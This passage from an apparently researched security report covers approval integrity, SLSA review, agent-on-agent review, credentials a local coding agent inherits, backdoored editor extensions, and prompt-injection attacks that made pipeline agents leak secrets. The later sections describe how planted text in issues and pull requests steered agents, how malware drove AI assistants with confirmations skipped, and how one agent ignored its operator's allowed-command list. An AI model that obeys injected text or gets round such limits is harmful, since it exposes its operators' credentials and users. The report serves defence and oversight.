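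*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) proposes a property called authority-set integrity to close this gap. The authority set is every repository file the run is configured to read. An approval has this property if it covers the whole set, so the run reads no repository content that the approval doesn't cover.

To enforce this, the approval record stores a digest, a short fingerprint of the approved files that changes whenever their content changes. Just before the run, a checker recalculates the digest from the current files and stops the run if the two differ. For tools that load a whole folder, the digest must also cover the list of files in it, so that adding a file ends the approval. The approval is sound if it covers every file the run reads. Covering more files is still safe, but the approval then lapses when someone edits an unrelated file.

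The simplest sound approval covers an entire commit, and the job runs exactly that commit. Hossen recommends this wherever possible. This approach also fixes workflows that fetch a branch by name after approval and so run whatever the branch contains by then. It doesn't suit an approval meant to last through many changes, such as permission for an agent to run a deployment command for the next month, because the next commit would end the permission.

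Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All 296 were ordinary development, but a check on the approved file alone would have missed them, as would a GitHub rule that required special review only for that file. Hossen chose the repositories to show different ways in which one file leads to others, so the percentage is not a general rate. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

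In one demonstration, Hossen approved a program that decides how many people must review a change, then edited one line of its settings file in a local copy. The edit lowered the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the program file passed because that file hadn't changed, but a check on the full set of files failed.

Listing the files an approval covers is harder than calculating their digest. In June 2026 Hossen asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, to produce approval records for four tasks. The digest was correct in 61 of 62 records, but the agents chose different files from one run to the next. Two records for a Terraform deployment left out all 42 Terraform files, and the omission was not visible from the form of the records.

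People found the job difficult too. Hossen audited 30 draft sets, left only eight unchanged and abandoned seven that couldn't be completed. Hossen concludes that a checker should get the list from a source it can verify, such as Terraform's saved plan or a list the team reviews and keeps in the repository. An agent's list can serve as a proposal to compare with that source.

The property covers only files in the repository. A run may also use outside software packages, third-party workflow steps and software installed on the runner, all of which need separate controls.

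### How SLSA's requirements compare

SLSA is a standard for protecting software against tampering on its way to users. Its *Source* requirements set four levels for how an organisation manages its code. Only Level 4, the highest, requires review. Two "trusted persons", either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so two agents can't meet the requirement.

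The approval must cover the final revision, which on GitHub means cancelling old approvals after a new push. An approval also applies to only one context, such as a particular branch, so moving reviewed code to another context normally requires another review.

For code written by agents, SLSA Level 4 can be stricter than GitHub's usual arrangement. Suppose a developer asks Copilot for a change and a colleague gives the one approval the repository requires. Two people took part, but the developer may never have read the code. Copilot isn't a trusted person, so the safest reading of SLSA is that two humans must review the result. Because GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval, the team would have to require two approvals from other people.

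SLSA also calls for continuous enforcement. If an administrator turns off a rule to merge one urgent change, the organisation loses its unbroken record for that rule and has to start again from a later revision. GitHub lets administrators make such exceptions, but a company that wants to claim Level 4 would have to account for them.

SLSA lets a "trusted robot" merge changes without two-party review, and gives Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to software packages, as an example. The robot must work in defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A language-model agent could meet this definition and still be unsafe to exempt, because an outsider who plants instructions in a bug report may change what the agent does without touching its code. An agent that reads text from strangers therefore shouldn't qualify.

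The *Source* requirements cover the repository, not deployment. But from Level 2, the hosting system must produce tamper-resistant records of who changed the code and which controls applied. A company could set its deployment job to refuse any version whose records don't show the required review.

### Whether a second agent can approve

Teams that run many agents may want one agent to review another's work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies would accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and would add a human when the stakes are high. They tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a human must approve. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so even moderate-stakes work may go beyond what they recommend.

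OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews an action and recommends passing it to a human. It says a company should never rely on advisory checks alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. It also classes production changes as consequential actions, for which a company should define an enforced limit and the approval required. This is compatible with the agencies' position as long as "moderate stakes" excludes releases to production. A company that classed routine releases as moderate could follow the agencies' wording and still rely on advisory checks alone, which OpenAI considers insufficient.

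A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad changes get past both. Now suppose a shared cause makes both fail on 10% of bad changes. To keep each reviewer's total at 20%, each must independently miss 11.1% of the rest, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. Then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² = 11.1% of bad changes get past both, almost three times as many as before.

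| Number of reviewers | Bad changes that all of them miss, if independent | Bad changes that all of them miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

These rates are invented, but they show why adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. The shared cause keeps the joint miss rate from falling below 10%, however many reviewers there are. Halving the shared cause to 5% would lower the joint miss rate for two reviewers to 7.4%, which is better than adding a third reviewer.

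Two agents can fail for the same reason, since they may use the same model, follow the same instructions or read the same misleading comment in the code. The author agent's explanation of its change can also mislead the reviewer. Two people can also miss the same problem, for instance because they both trust a passing test, but hidden instructions aimed at a model are less likely to work on a person.

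The risk is greater when an attacker searches for a weakness that both agents share. An attacker who finds text that fools both can use it every time, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to this risk.

The safest role for a reviewing agent is to block changes without being able to approve them. GitHub gives AI review a similar supporting role. By default, a security scanner and Copilot code review check the code Copilot writes, but a human must still review and merge the pull request. This works only if people keep reading carefully. If an agent misses 20% of bad changes, and a human reviewer who also used to miss 20% starts missing 60% because the agent has already looked, the pair misses 12% even if their mistakes are independent.

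If a company lets one agent approve another's work, it should at least give the reviewer a separate operator, separate credentials and instructions that the author cannot edit. Using a model from another vendor as the reviewer may help, but the two models may still miss the same problems. The company can test this by giving both agents the same set of known bad changes and counting how many get past both.

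### What human review costs, and what can skip it

Few published figures show how much time and effort it takes to review agents' work. GitHub says it lets administrators skip approval of Copilot's pipeline runs because waiting for approval slows feedback, but it doesn't say by how much.

Hossen measured how often people would have to approve again, but not how long that would take. If a standing approval covers every file that a run reads, about one commit in ten ends the approval. The rate varied with the type of file, from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy files to 131 of 277 for reusable workflow steps kept in the repository.

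For a team that makes 50 commits a week, those rates would mean about five new approvals on average (50 minutes of review), one for policy files (10 minutes) and 24 for the reusable steps (4 hours). These times assume ten minutes per approval and leave out the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer. There is little reason to skip the review at the low end, but at the high end a team would do better to pin each run to a commit, or to move files that change often away from files that set permissions.

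Whether a change can skip review depends on the effects it could have, and its size is a poor guide to them. For example, Hossen's one-line edit removed the human approval requirement.

| Change | Can it skip human review? |
|---|---|
| Edits on an agent's own branch | Yes, until someone proposes a merge, provided that no job with secrets or write permission runs the branch |
| A generated file | Yes, if a separate program can regenerate it from approved files and get an identical result |
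| An approved version copied to a release branch | Yes, if nothing else changes and the release still needs its own approval |
| Documentation | Only if neither the build nor another agent reads it |
| A software package update | Usually no, because it brings in code that nobody at the company wrote |
| Workflow files, ownership files, tests and permissions | No |

SLSA's exemption for Dependabot is more permissive for package updates. The exemption may be reasonable for a package that never runs during the build and that the team can easily remove. By default, Copilot checks new packages against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but this check can't catch a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

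The agent must not categorise its own changes, as it could with the "routine" label in the worked example. A program the agent cannot edit should sort changes by the files they touch and send anything it doesn't recognise to a person.

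## Finding and cutting what an agent inherits from a developer's device

Even a strict approval rule fails if an intruder can get into both the author's account and the approver's from one laptop. To prevent that, a team has to know which credentials each laptop holds and which programs can use them.

### Why a local agent can use whatever its user can

Windows, macOS and Linux settle most access requests by checking which user account a program runs under. Which program is asking matters much less. When a developer starts a coding agent from the command line, the agent runs under the developer's account, and so does every command it issues. By default, the agent can therefore use:

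- the files the developer can open, including those where command-line tools for cloud and code-hosting services save their logins
- environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it, and which often contain passwords and keys
- the key agent, a background program (with no AI in it) that holds the developer's unlocked keys for SSH, a standard way to log in to other computers and to send code to a repository
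- signed-in sessions, because browsers and desktop apps save tokens so that people don't have to log in every time

A key agent answers login challenges on request without revealing the keys, so a program that can contact it can log in wherever the developer can, as long as the keys stay loaded.

An agent does not always inherit all of a developer's access. Some password stores release a secret only to the application that saved it, and some hardware keys must be touched before each use. macOS prompts the user for permission before an application first reads certain folders, but an agent started from a terminal generally shares any permission the developer has already given the terminal.

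The extensions that developers install in a code editor have much the same access. In February 2026 the security company LayerX told Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that extensions could read the AI keys and session tokens the editor stores. According to VPNCentral's *Cursor extension flaw can expose developer API keys and session tokens*, Cursor replied that extensions operate within the same local trust boundary as the user. Desktop systems normally work this way, but it means that a colour theme written by a stranger may be able to read a company's keys.

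### Malware that uses the agent, and agents that expose the developer

Malware on a developer's device can steal the agent's login, its key for the AI service and any connections the developer has set up for it, such as one to a customer database. It can also run the agent. According to HEAL Security, researchers at Socket, a software-security company, found that a tampered extension for the security scanner Trivy ran AI assistants already installed on the device, including Claude, Codex and Gemini. It started each one in its most permissive mode, which skips the usual requests for confirmation, and instructed it to search the device in depth.

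Similarly, in August 2025, malware in compromised versions of Nx, a tool for building software, reportedly used AI tools it found on victims' devices.

The assistants in the Trivy case gave the malware a capable search tool that the developer had already installed and whose traffic to an AI company might not look suspicious. They probably gave it access to few files that it couldn't already read, because they ran under the developer's account. Putting the agent in a sandbox (a restricted environment) doesn't stop malware outside the sandbox from starting another copy of the agent outside it or reading the files directly.

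A compromised agent or extension can also give an attacker access to everything the developer can use. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* lists several routes for such an attack, including software packages, files of standing instructions for the agent, and MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Developers usually have elevated privileges, so the attacker may be able to move from the device to production systems. Gumbley and Ryan also warn that developers get tired of approving an agent's actions and start trusting its output without checking it.

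Isolation is much more useful when the attacker starts inside the agent's environment, because they have to get out of it. For each device, a team should therefore separately assess what an attacker gains by taking over the agent and by taking over the developer's account.

### The malicious Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered version affected at most 5,000 users and was not developed by Anthropic. The original notice listed only version 2.1.313, but a week later Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) also listed 2.1.312.

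OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) explains that someone inserted 66 lines of hostile code before the genuine code in the extension's main script. The rest of the extension was unchanged. The hostile code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so the developer didn't have to click anything or give the agent a task.

The code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the device. Most of what it did required only an ordinary user's permissions.

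| Action | Needs administrator rights? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sending details of the device and user to the attacker | No | Worked until the hosting company took the attacker's server offline |
| Adding the attacker's key to those allowed to log in as the developer | No | Worked |
| Restarting itself after a reboot | No, although on Windows it first tried a method with higher privileges | Worked |
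| Turning on the device's SSH service | Yes | Failed on most Macs and Windows devices |

The last step failed, which kept the attacker out of most devices. But a Mac was still exposed if its owner had already turned on remote login, or turned it on later while the attacker's server was still running. Denying developers administrator rights is still worthwhile, but here it would have stopped only one of the four actions.

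The details sent to the attacker included the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company, which found that the values stayed on the device. The attacker could still tell from the names which devices held cloud credentials and were worth accessing first. Cursor advised affected users to replace every credential accessible from the device, since the attacker could have read the values later through the backdoor. A developer without a list of those credentials would have had to identify them during the incident.

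At most 5,000 users got the extension. That figure doesn't count the devices the attacker logged in to, which may be far fewer.

Accounts also differ on where the malicious version appeared. Phorion and OpenSourceMalware both said they found it on Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that the Open VSX version was compromised. OpenSourceMalware did not know how the attacker had published the extension. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt its marketplace, which is consistent with the attacker having breached that marketplace but doesn't prove it. Microsoft published an analysis on 30 October and, according to Mynavi News, said that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

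The extension appeared under its genuine publisher's name, so checking the name would not have protected users. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends a short review window before a team installs new versions of developer tools. The malicious versions were available for 11 hours, so a team that waited 24 hours would have avoided them. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for fixes that somebody has verified.

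### Worms that spread through publishing rights

Some malware uses a developer's credentials to reach other developers. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It took GitHub tokens from the devices it infected and searched for other secrets. According to Elastic, which sells search and security software, the worm then used the stolen tokens to add malicious code to the same developer's other packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages could be infected too.

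Elastic counts more than 46,000 malicious packages in the first wave alone, while another vendor's summary of the campaign gives about 700. Part of the gap might exist because the vendors counted different waves, or because one counted every version of a package separately. The higher figure needs more caution because Elastic gives no source for it, and because the worm spread by altering packages that real developers already owned.

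The Eclipse Foundation raised a similar objection to reports about GlassWorm, a 2025 campaign that spread through editor extensions. As The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025) reports, the foundation said that the published count of 35,800 downloads included downloads generated by bots and by tricks to make the extensions look popular. It also rejected the label "self-replicating worm", because the malware had to steal developers' credentials before it could spread further.

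A worm that depends on stolen credentials can't spread from a device that holds none it can use. As a rough model of the spread, suppose each infected developer can publish *p* packages, *n* devices install each malicious version before someone removes it, and a share *s* of those devices hold publishing rights. Each infected device with publishing rights then leads to *p × n × s* more such devices.

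With 6 packages, 5 installations each and publishing rights on 10% of devices, the result is 6 × 5 × 0.1 = 3, so the number of infections triples at every step. If only 2% of devices hold publishing rights, the result is 0.6 and the worm dies out. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that no device installs two of the packages, but it shows that a team that removes publishing rights from its laptops also protects the people who use its packages.

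### Taking the inventory

A developer can list what an agent inherits in five steps:

1. Search the home folder, environment variables, key agent, password store and browser for credentials. Record their names and locations but not their values, or the inventory becomes worth stealing too.
2. Look up each credential with the service that issued it, because a token's file rarely shows everything the token can do.
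3. Record when it expires and whether the device can renew it. An eight-hour session that renews itself for 90 days is in practice a 90-day credential.
4. Add whatever the credential can trigger, using the method for tracing an agent's reach.
5. Note whether the current task needs it. If no task does, revoke it.

The table gives typical answers, although lifetimes vary between services and a company may have set its own.

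| Credential | What it can change | How long it usually lasts | Does a coding task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host (SSH key or access token) | Every repository the account can write to | Keys last until someone removes them, and tokens from days to indefinitely | Usually, but for one repository |
| Cloud (stored key or signed-in session) | Whatever its role allows, which for an administrator includes creating new accounts and keys | Stored keys last until someone revokes them, and sessions usually for hours | Rarely, since a separate test account is often enough |
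| Package registry (publishing token) | New versions of every package it covers | From hours to indefinitely | Almost never, since a pipeline can publish |
| AI service (key or login) | Spending, and any data or tools connected to the account | Keys often last until someone revokes them, and logins for days or weeks | Yes, so that the agent can call its model |
| Browser session | Almost anything the person can do on the site, including approving changes | Often days or weeks | No, since an agent that tests web pages can use an empty browser profile |

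The most serious access is often found in the fourth step. In the GhostAction campaign of September 2025, attackers altered workflow files so that pipelines would send them secrets. Elastic describes such attacks as starting with stolen developer credentials. It says the campaign compromised 327 GitHub users and took 3,325 secrets, about ten per user, from 817 repositories. Because the attackers took the secrets from pipelines, a search of the developers' laptops could have missed them all.

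Browser sessions are easy to overlook because developers don't think of them as credentials. In a 2025 case that Kaspersky investigated, a developer installed a fake Cursor extension that promised to help with a programming language but instead installed software that collects data from browsers, email and cryptocurrency wallets. The developer lost $500,000, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. A browser session at a code host could be just as valuable, since it may let an intruder approve changes. GitLab can require approvers to log in again, which makes this harder unless the malware also records what the developer types.

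The inventory should also cover the developer's accounts. Knostic's *Revoking Your Token Won't Save You* describes malicious extensions that plant access in a developer's GitHub account. That access remains even after the developer changes the password, revokes the stolen token and removes the extension. Knostic sells security products and has a commercial interest in such findings, but checking for planted access takes little effort. The developer can compare the keys and applications that the account accepts with the ones they remember adding.

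### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in a shop's checkout service. The task needs one repository, but the laptop has write access to 40, publishing rights for 6 packages, and a cloud administrator session that expires in eight hours.

The agent therefore starts with write access to 39 repositories it doesn't need. If 12 of those have pipelines that can read secrets, an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to get those secrets by editing the workflow files. The attacker could also get malicious code into every project that automatically installs new versions of the 6 packages. The cloud session expires after eight hours, but its administrator rights would let the attacker create a new account with a permanent key before then.

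The company then moves the agent to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine contains a copy of the checkout repository, a token that can push to one branch, and a key for the AI service. It has no publishing token, cloud session or browser login, and shares no folders with the laptop.

That limits a compromised agent, but the laptop still holds the same credentials, so the company also takes credentials off it. The developer keeps write access to the 4 repositories in regular use, a pipeline takes over publishing, and cloud administrators sign in from a separate device.

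| Who the attacker controls | Laptop as found | After isolating the agent | After also clearing the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 40 repositories, 6 packages and the whole cloud account | One branch of one repository | One branch of one repository |
| The developer's account on the laptop | 40 repositories, 6 packages and the whole cloud account | 40 repositories, 6 packages and the whole cloud account | 4 repositories |

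The table covers only what the attacker can change directly. The pipeline still runs the code on the agent's branch, so the agent can still get any secrets that the pipeline job can read. If the pipelines of the 4 repositories can publish packages or deploy, an intruder on the laptop may regain that ability through them. The company has to repeat the trace from each repository before it can rely on the smaller numbers.

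The developer can also undo the isolation by accident, for example by downloading the branch and running it on the laptop to test the fix. The agent's code would then run under the developer's account, with access to everything the virtual machine was meant to keep from it. It is safer to test the fix in the virtual machine.

Sometimes code can run without the developer deliberately starting it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a flaw in Cursor before version 3.0.0 that let a file in a project, including one the agent had created, make the editor run commands under the user's account without separate approval. A sandboxed agent might therefore have been able to act outside its sandbox by writing a file. Cursor has fixed the flaw, but it shows why a team shouldn't rely entirely on a sandbox built into the same application as the agent.

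### What each form of isolation still exposes

The main options differ in how much they separate and in what an intruder on the device can do about it.

| Option | What it keeps from a compromised agent | What it still exposes | If an intruder controls the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The developer's private files, key agent and browser sessions | Files open to every account, services running on the device, and the network | The intruder can enter the agent's account with administrator rights, or in the way the developer does |
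| Container (a walled-off set of files and processes) | The same, and most of the device's other files and programs | Folders and credentials that the developer shares with it, and flaws in the core of the operating system it runs on | The intruder can usually read and change what is inside |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate operating system | Shared folders, shared clipboards and any credentials passed in | The intruder can usually copy its disk or take control of it |
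| Remote workspace | Whatever stays on the laptop | Everything in the workspace, including credentials copied there | The intruder can open the workspace with the developer's session |
| Restricted network access | Connections to unapproved destinations | Files and credentials within the agent's reach, and misuse of approved destinations | The limit holds only if equipment outside the device enforces it |

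A separate account takes the least work to set up and stops the simplest form of inheritance, provided that the agent's account has no administrator rights. A container can provide stronger separation, but only if the developer shares very little with it. Sharing the whole home folder gives the agent most of the files it would have inherited without the container. Forwarding the developer's key agent lets the AI agent log in wherever the developer's keys work. Access to the program that manages the containers may let the agent start a new container that includes the device's own files.

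A virtual machine is a better choice for an agent that runs code from strangers, since the code would have to break through another layer to reach the laptop, but it takes more memory and starts more slowly. A remote workspace moves the work off the laptop and is easy to delete after each task. But if a company copies all 40 repositories and the cloud session into the workspace, the agent will have the same access to them there as it had on the laptop.

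Network limits work best combined with one of the other options. In the Cursor case, allowing connections only to approved destinations would have blocked the report to the attacker's server and the tunnel for remote login. It would not have stopped an agent from sending secrets to a repository on an approved code host or including them in a request to its AI service. The limits also have to cover the editor as well as the commands an agent runs, and Thoughtworks recommends controls on files, credentials and outbound connections for both.

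That advice matters because the malicious Claude Code extension ran in the editor. A sandbox around the agent's commands would have left the extension outside it, with the developer's full access. A remote workspace would have contained the extension only if the editor ran it there and not on the laptop.

None of these options makes a compromised device safe, because the developer uses the same device to set up and enter the agent's environment. Some may still slow an intruder. For example, an intruder without administrator rights may have to wait until the developer next opens the agent's account. But a team should assume that an intruder who controls the device will eventually control the agent too.

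The damage depends on which credentials the intruder finds on the laptop or can obtain through it. A credential broker, which issues or uses credentials on an agent's behalf, can keep permanent keys off the laptop, but an intruder may still be able to make requests through the broker while the developer is signed in. Approvals for production should therefore come from a different person on a different device.

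## Limiting pipeline agents that read text from strangers

Moving an agent from a laptop to a pipeline separates it from the developer's logins but can expose it to text from many more people. Teams use pipeline agents to sort incoming bug reports and requests, which GitHub calls issues, and to review pull requests. On a public repository, almost anyone with a GitHub account can submit either, and so can attempt prompt injection without first compromising a device.

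The runner usually holds secrets worth stealing, such as the key to the agent's model or the job's GitHub token. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described three widely used agents that read text from GitHub as part of their task and run tools in response, in a job that holds the repository's credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post.

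### How triggers bring outside text and secrets together

A trigger is the event that starts a workflow. On GitHub, it also affects which credentials the job can have.

| Trigger | Whose text the agent may read | What the job can hold |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | The outsider who opened the pull request | A read-only token and, by default, no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The same outsider | Repository secrets and a token that can write |
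| `issues` or `issue_comment` | Anyone who can open an issue or comment on one | Repository secrets and a token that can write |
| `workflow_run`, which follows another workflow | Anyone whose text or files the earlier workflow handled | Repository secrets and a token that can write, even if the earlier workflow had neither |
| `schedule` | Anyone, if the agent reads open issues | Repository secrets and a token that can write |

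The first row suits ordinary tests but not AI agents, because GitHub withholds all secrets, including the model key. A team that wants an agent to review outsiders' pull requests therefore has a reason to switch to `pull_request_target`. With that trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository itself, so the outsider can't change the job's steps. This protects a job that runs a fixed script and never runs the outsider's code, but it does much less for an agent that the outsider's text can steer.

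Teams can also limit who may start the agent, but these limits sometimes fail. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes ways any outsider can bypass some optional settings and start an AI workflow. Even when the limits work, a maintainer may start the agent on a stranger's issue, and the agent then reads the stranger's text with the maintainer's approval.

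Another agent can weaken a limit on who may start a workflow. Pillar Security examined the repository for Google's ADK, a toolkit for building agents. Only highly privileged users could start two of the agent workflows there, but the maintainers also ran an agent that sorted incoming pull requests. If such an agent's account counts as privileged, a stranger who can influence what the agent writes may be able to start the restricted workflows through it.

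### What researchers obtained from the vendors' agents

Guan called his findings "Comment and Control" because GitHub comments and titles carried the instructions to the agent and could carry the stolen credentials back. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a second set of tests in July and August 2026. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories, in their default configurations. The vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's mistake for the results.

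| Tests | Agent | Outcome | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request title made the agent reveal credentials, including its API key | A $100 bounty and a warning in the documentation |
| Comment and Control | Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue title and comments made the agent reveal its full API key | A bounty |
| Comment and Control | GitHub's Copilot agent | Instructions that human readers couldn't see led to stolen credentials | A $500 bounty |
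| Novee | Anthropic's Claude Code Action | Meged recovered secrets in successive rounds | Bounties and a patch after each round |
| Novee | Google's Gemini CLI | The agent ignored a restriction that its operator had set | A public advisory and new trust rules |
| Novee | OpenAI's Codex | Text from one stage became instructions for a stage with more privileges | A workflow split into isolated jobs |

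GitHub's Copilot had the most protection of the three agents Guan tested. ThreatCluster's copy of a report by The Register lists a filter on the credentials available to the agent, a scan for secrets in its output and a network firewall, in addition to the model's own defences. Guan still obtained credentials. Rankiteo's *GitHub, Anthropic and Google* says Microsoft, which owns GitHub, first dismissed his report as a known issue.

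The same article says Anthropic now recommends that a maintainer approve outside contributions before the agent reads them. This keeps strangers from starting the agent at will. But a maintainer who reads only the displayed page would have missed the hidden instructions in the Copilot test, so approval has to depend more on trusting the contributor than on checking the text.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, a catalogue number that lets customers track a flaw. Customers who had pinned their workflows to an older version might therefore never learn that they needed to update.

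Google handled Meged's findings more openly. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the April advisory, gives the flaws the maximum severity score of 10 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. It describes two flaws. In a pipeline, Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, even if the folder held a stranger's pull request. In the mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so permitting one harmless command allowed it to run any command.

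Version 0.39.1 fixed both, and workflows on the default setting received it automatically. According to the advisory, every team that uses the tool in a pipeline should still review its settings. Some workflows that relied on the automatic trust may stop working after the update.

Accounts of Meged's tests differ on which vendors' secrets he stole. Help Net Security reports stolen secrets only for Anthropic, while Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes secrets taken from the vendors' repositories without limiting the theft to one vendor. Witts also reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws.

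### How an issue could lead to a release at Cline

The Cline incident ended in an unauthorised release. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), reports that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The workflow's token could read the repository and edit issues but not push code.

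A permission review would probably have rated that token as low-risk. But the job also shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, where GitHub stores files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. Whoever controlled the issue-sorting job could plant files in the cache, and the release workflow would load them in a job that held Cline's publishing credentials. Tracing what the agent could reach through the cache would have led to those credentials and, through them, to the devices of everyone who installed Cline's releases.

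Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the credentials for nightly test releases gave the same access as the production credentials, because npm and the two extension marketplaces didn't separate nightly access from production access. Using those credentials only for nightly releases therefore didn't reduce the risk.

Adnan Khan, who discovered the flaw, reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The team checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

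On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on users' devices. This gave users a second agent that they hadn't chosen, with all of their own permissions. Rizwan says the release posed no security risk, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and nothing else in the package had changed, but that assessment is too generous.

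Rizwan explains how the flaw could expose the token but doesn't establish how the person who published version 2.3.0 obtained it. The token probably came from the issue-sorting workflow. Cline checked every release from the period across its four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version.

Cline has since removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

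### Whether the harness was at fault

Meged told Help Net Security that "in every case, prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". He places the real faults in the harness, which badly combined its decisions about what to trust. One component approves a command because the command only reads data, and another publishes the output by default. Each decision seems reasonable, but together they can send a secret to a public page.

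The vendors' fixes mostly support him. Google changed how its harness trusts folders and checks commands, and the advisory mentions no change to the model. OpenAI separated two stages that had shared a workspace. Anthropic's experience also fits his view. Witts reports that Meged got past its harness's 23 checks for dangerous commands and, after Anthropic removed the shell, recovered secrets through approved read commands. Each patch closed one route, but the agent could still read secrets and produce output that outsiders could see.

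The claim fits some findings better than others. Gemini CLI ignored its operator's list of permitted commands because of a failure in one component, not a combination of sensible decisions. At Cline, the dangerous connection was outside the harness, in a cache that belongs to the pipeline, so a team that audits only its agent software would miss it.

Calling prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" understates its importance, because a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would have stopped most of these attacks at the start. But no vendor offers such a model, and a team can change its pipeline today. Meged's company sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in finding such faults, but Google's advisory independently confirms the ones in Gemini.

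He advises the team to follow the agent's output, and any file or setting it can influence, to every later stage that has different privileges, and to check at each one whether the earlier judgment still holds. For example, being read-only is a poor reason to approve a command if the next stage publishes the command's output.

None of these tests measures how often attacks succeed. Guan and Meged chose their targets and worked until they found a way in, so their results show that skilled researchers could break these agents but give no success rate for ordinary attackers or ordinary repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes that other organisations using the same default configurations could have the same weaknesses, which also describes exposure rather than attacks.

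Wiz found badly configured workflows in repositories with more than 200,000 stars in total (stars are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Two projects the size of Gemini CLI, which has over 100,000 stars, would be enough to reach that total. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) briefly states that attackers had already exploited variants of the configuration mistakes it describes, but gives no count. Apart from Cline, this is the best evidence of real attacks. A team has good reason to fix these weaknesses, but nobody has published the figures needed to estimate its chance of being attacked.

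### Separating reading from writing

A safer pipeline assumes that a stranger will sometimes control the agent completely, and limits what the stranger gains. The team divides the work as follows:

1. An agent reads the outside text in a job with no secrets and no write access. It can read only material that the team would be willing to publish.
2. The agent produces a proposal in a fixed format, such as a list of labels. It can't act on the proposal itself.
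3. A separate job checks the proposal and performs one of a few allowed writes. An ordinary script does this, because a second model could fall for the same text. The script rejects anything that doesn't match the format, and never runs part of the proposal as a command.
4. The two jobs run on separate, fresh machines and share no writable folder or cache. Only the proposal passes between them.

The fourth step would have interrupted both the Codex and the Cline routes. On GitHub, the team has to stop the privileged workflows from loading the repository's cache, as Cline eventually did, because the agent's own workflow can write to that cache even if its file never mentions caching.

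The agent can't work without a model, but the team can keep the model key in a proxy, a small program outside the agent's environment that receives each request, adds the key, and forwards the request to the AI company. An attacker who controls the agent then can't steal the key but can still run up a bill through the proxy, so the proxy should enforce a spending limit.

The design is harder to apply when the agent's output is long. An agent that fixes bugs produces a patch, and no short list can cover the possible patches. The script can reject patches that touch workflow files or tests and open a pull request for the rest, but an independent reviewer still has to decide whether the code is safe. An agent that reviews pull requests produces free text, so the team should let it comment but not approve, and should make sure no other agent takes instructions from its comments.

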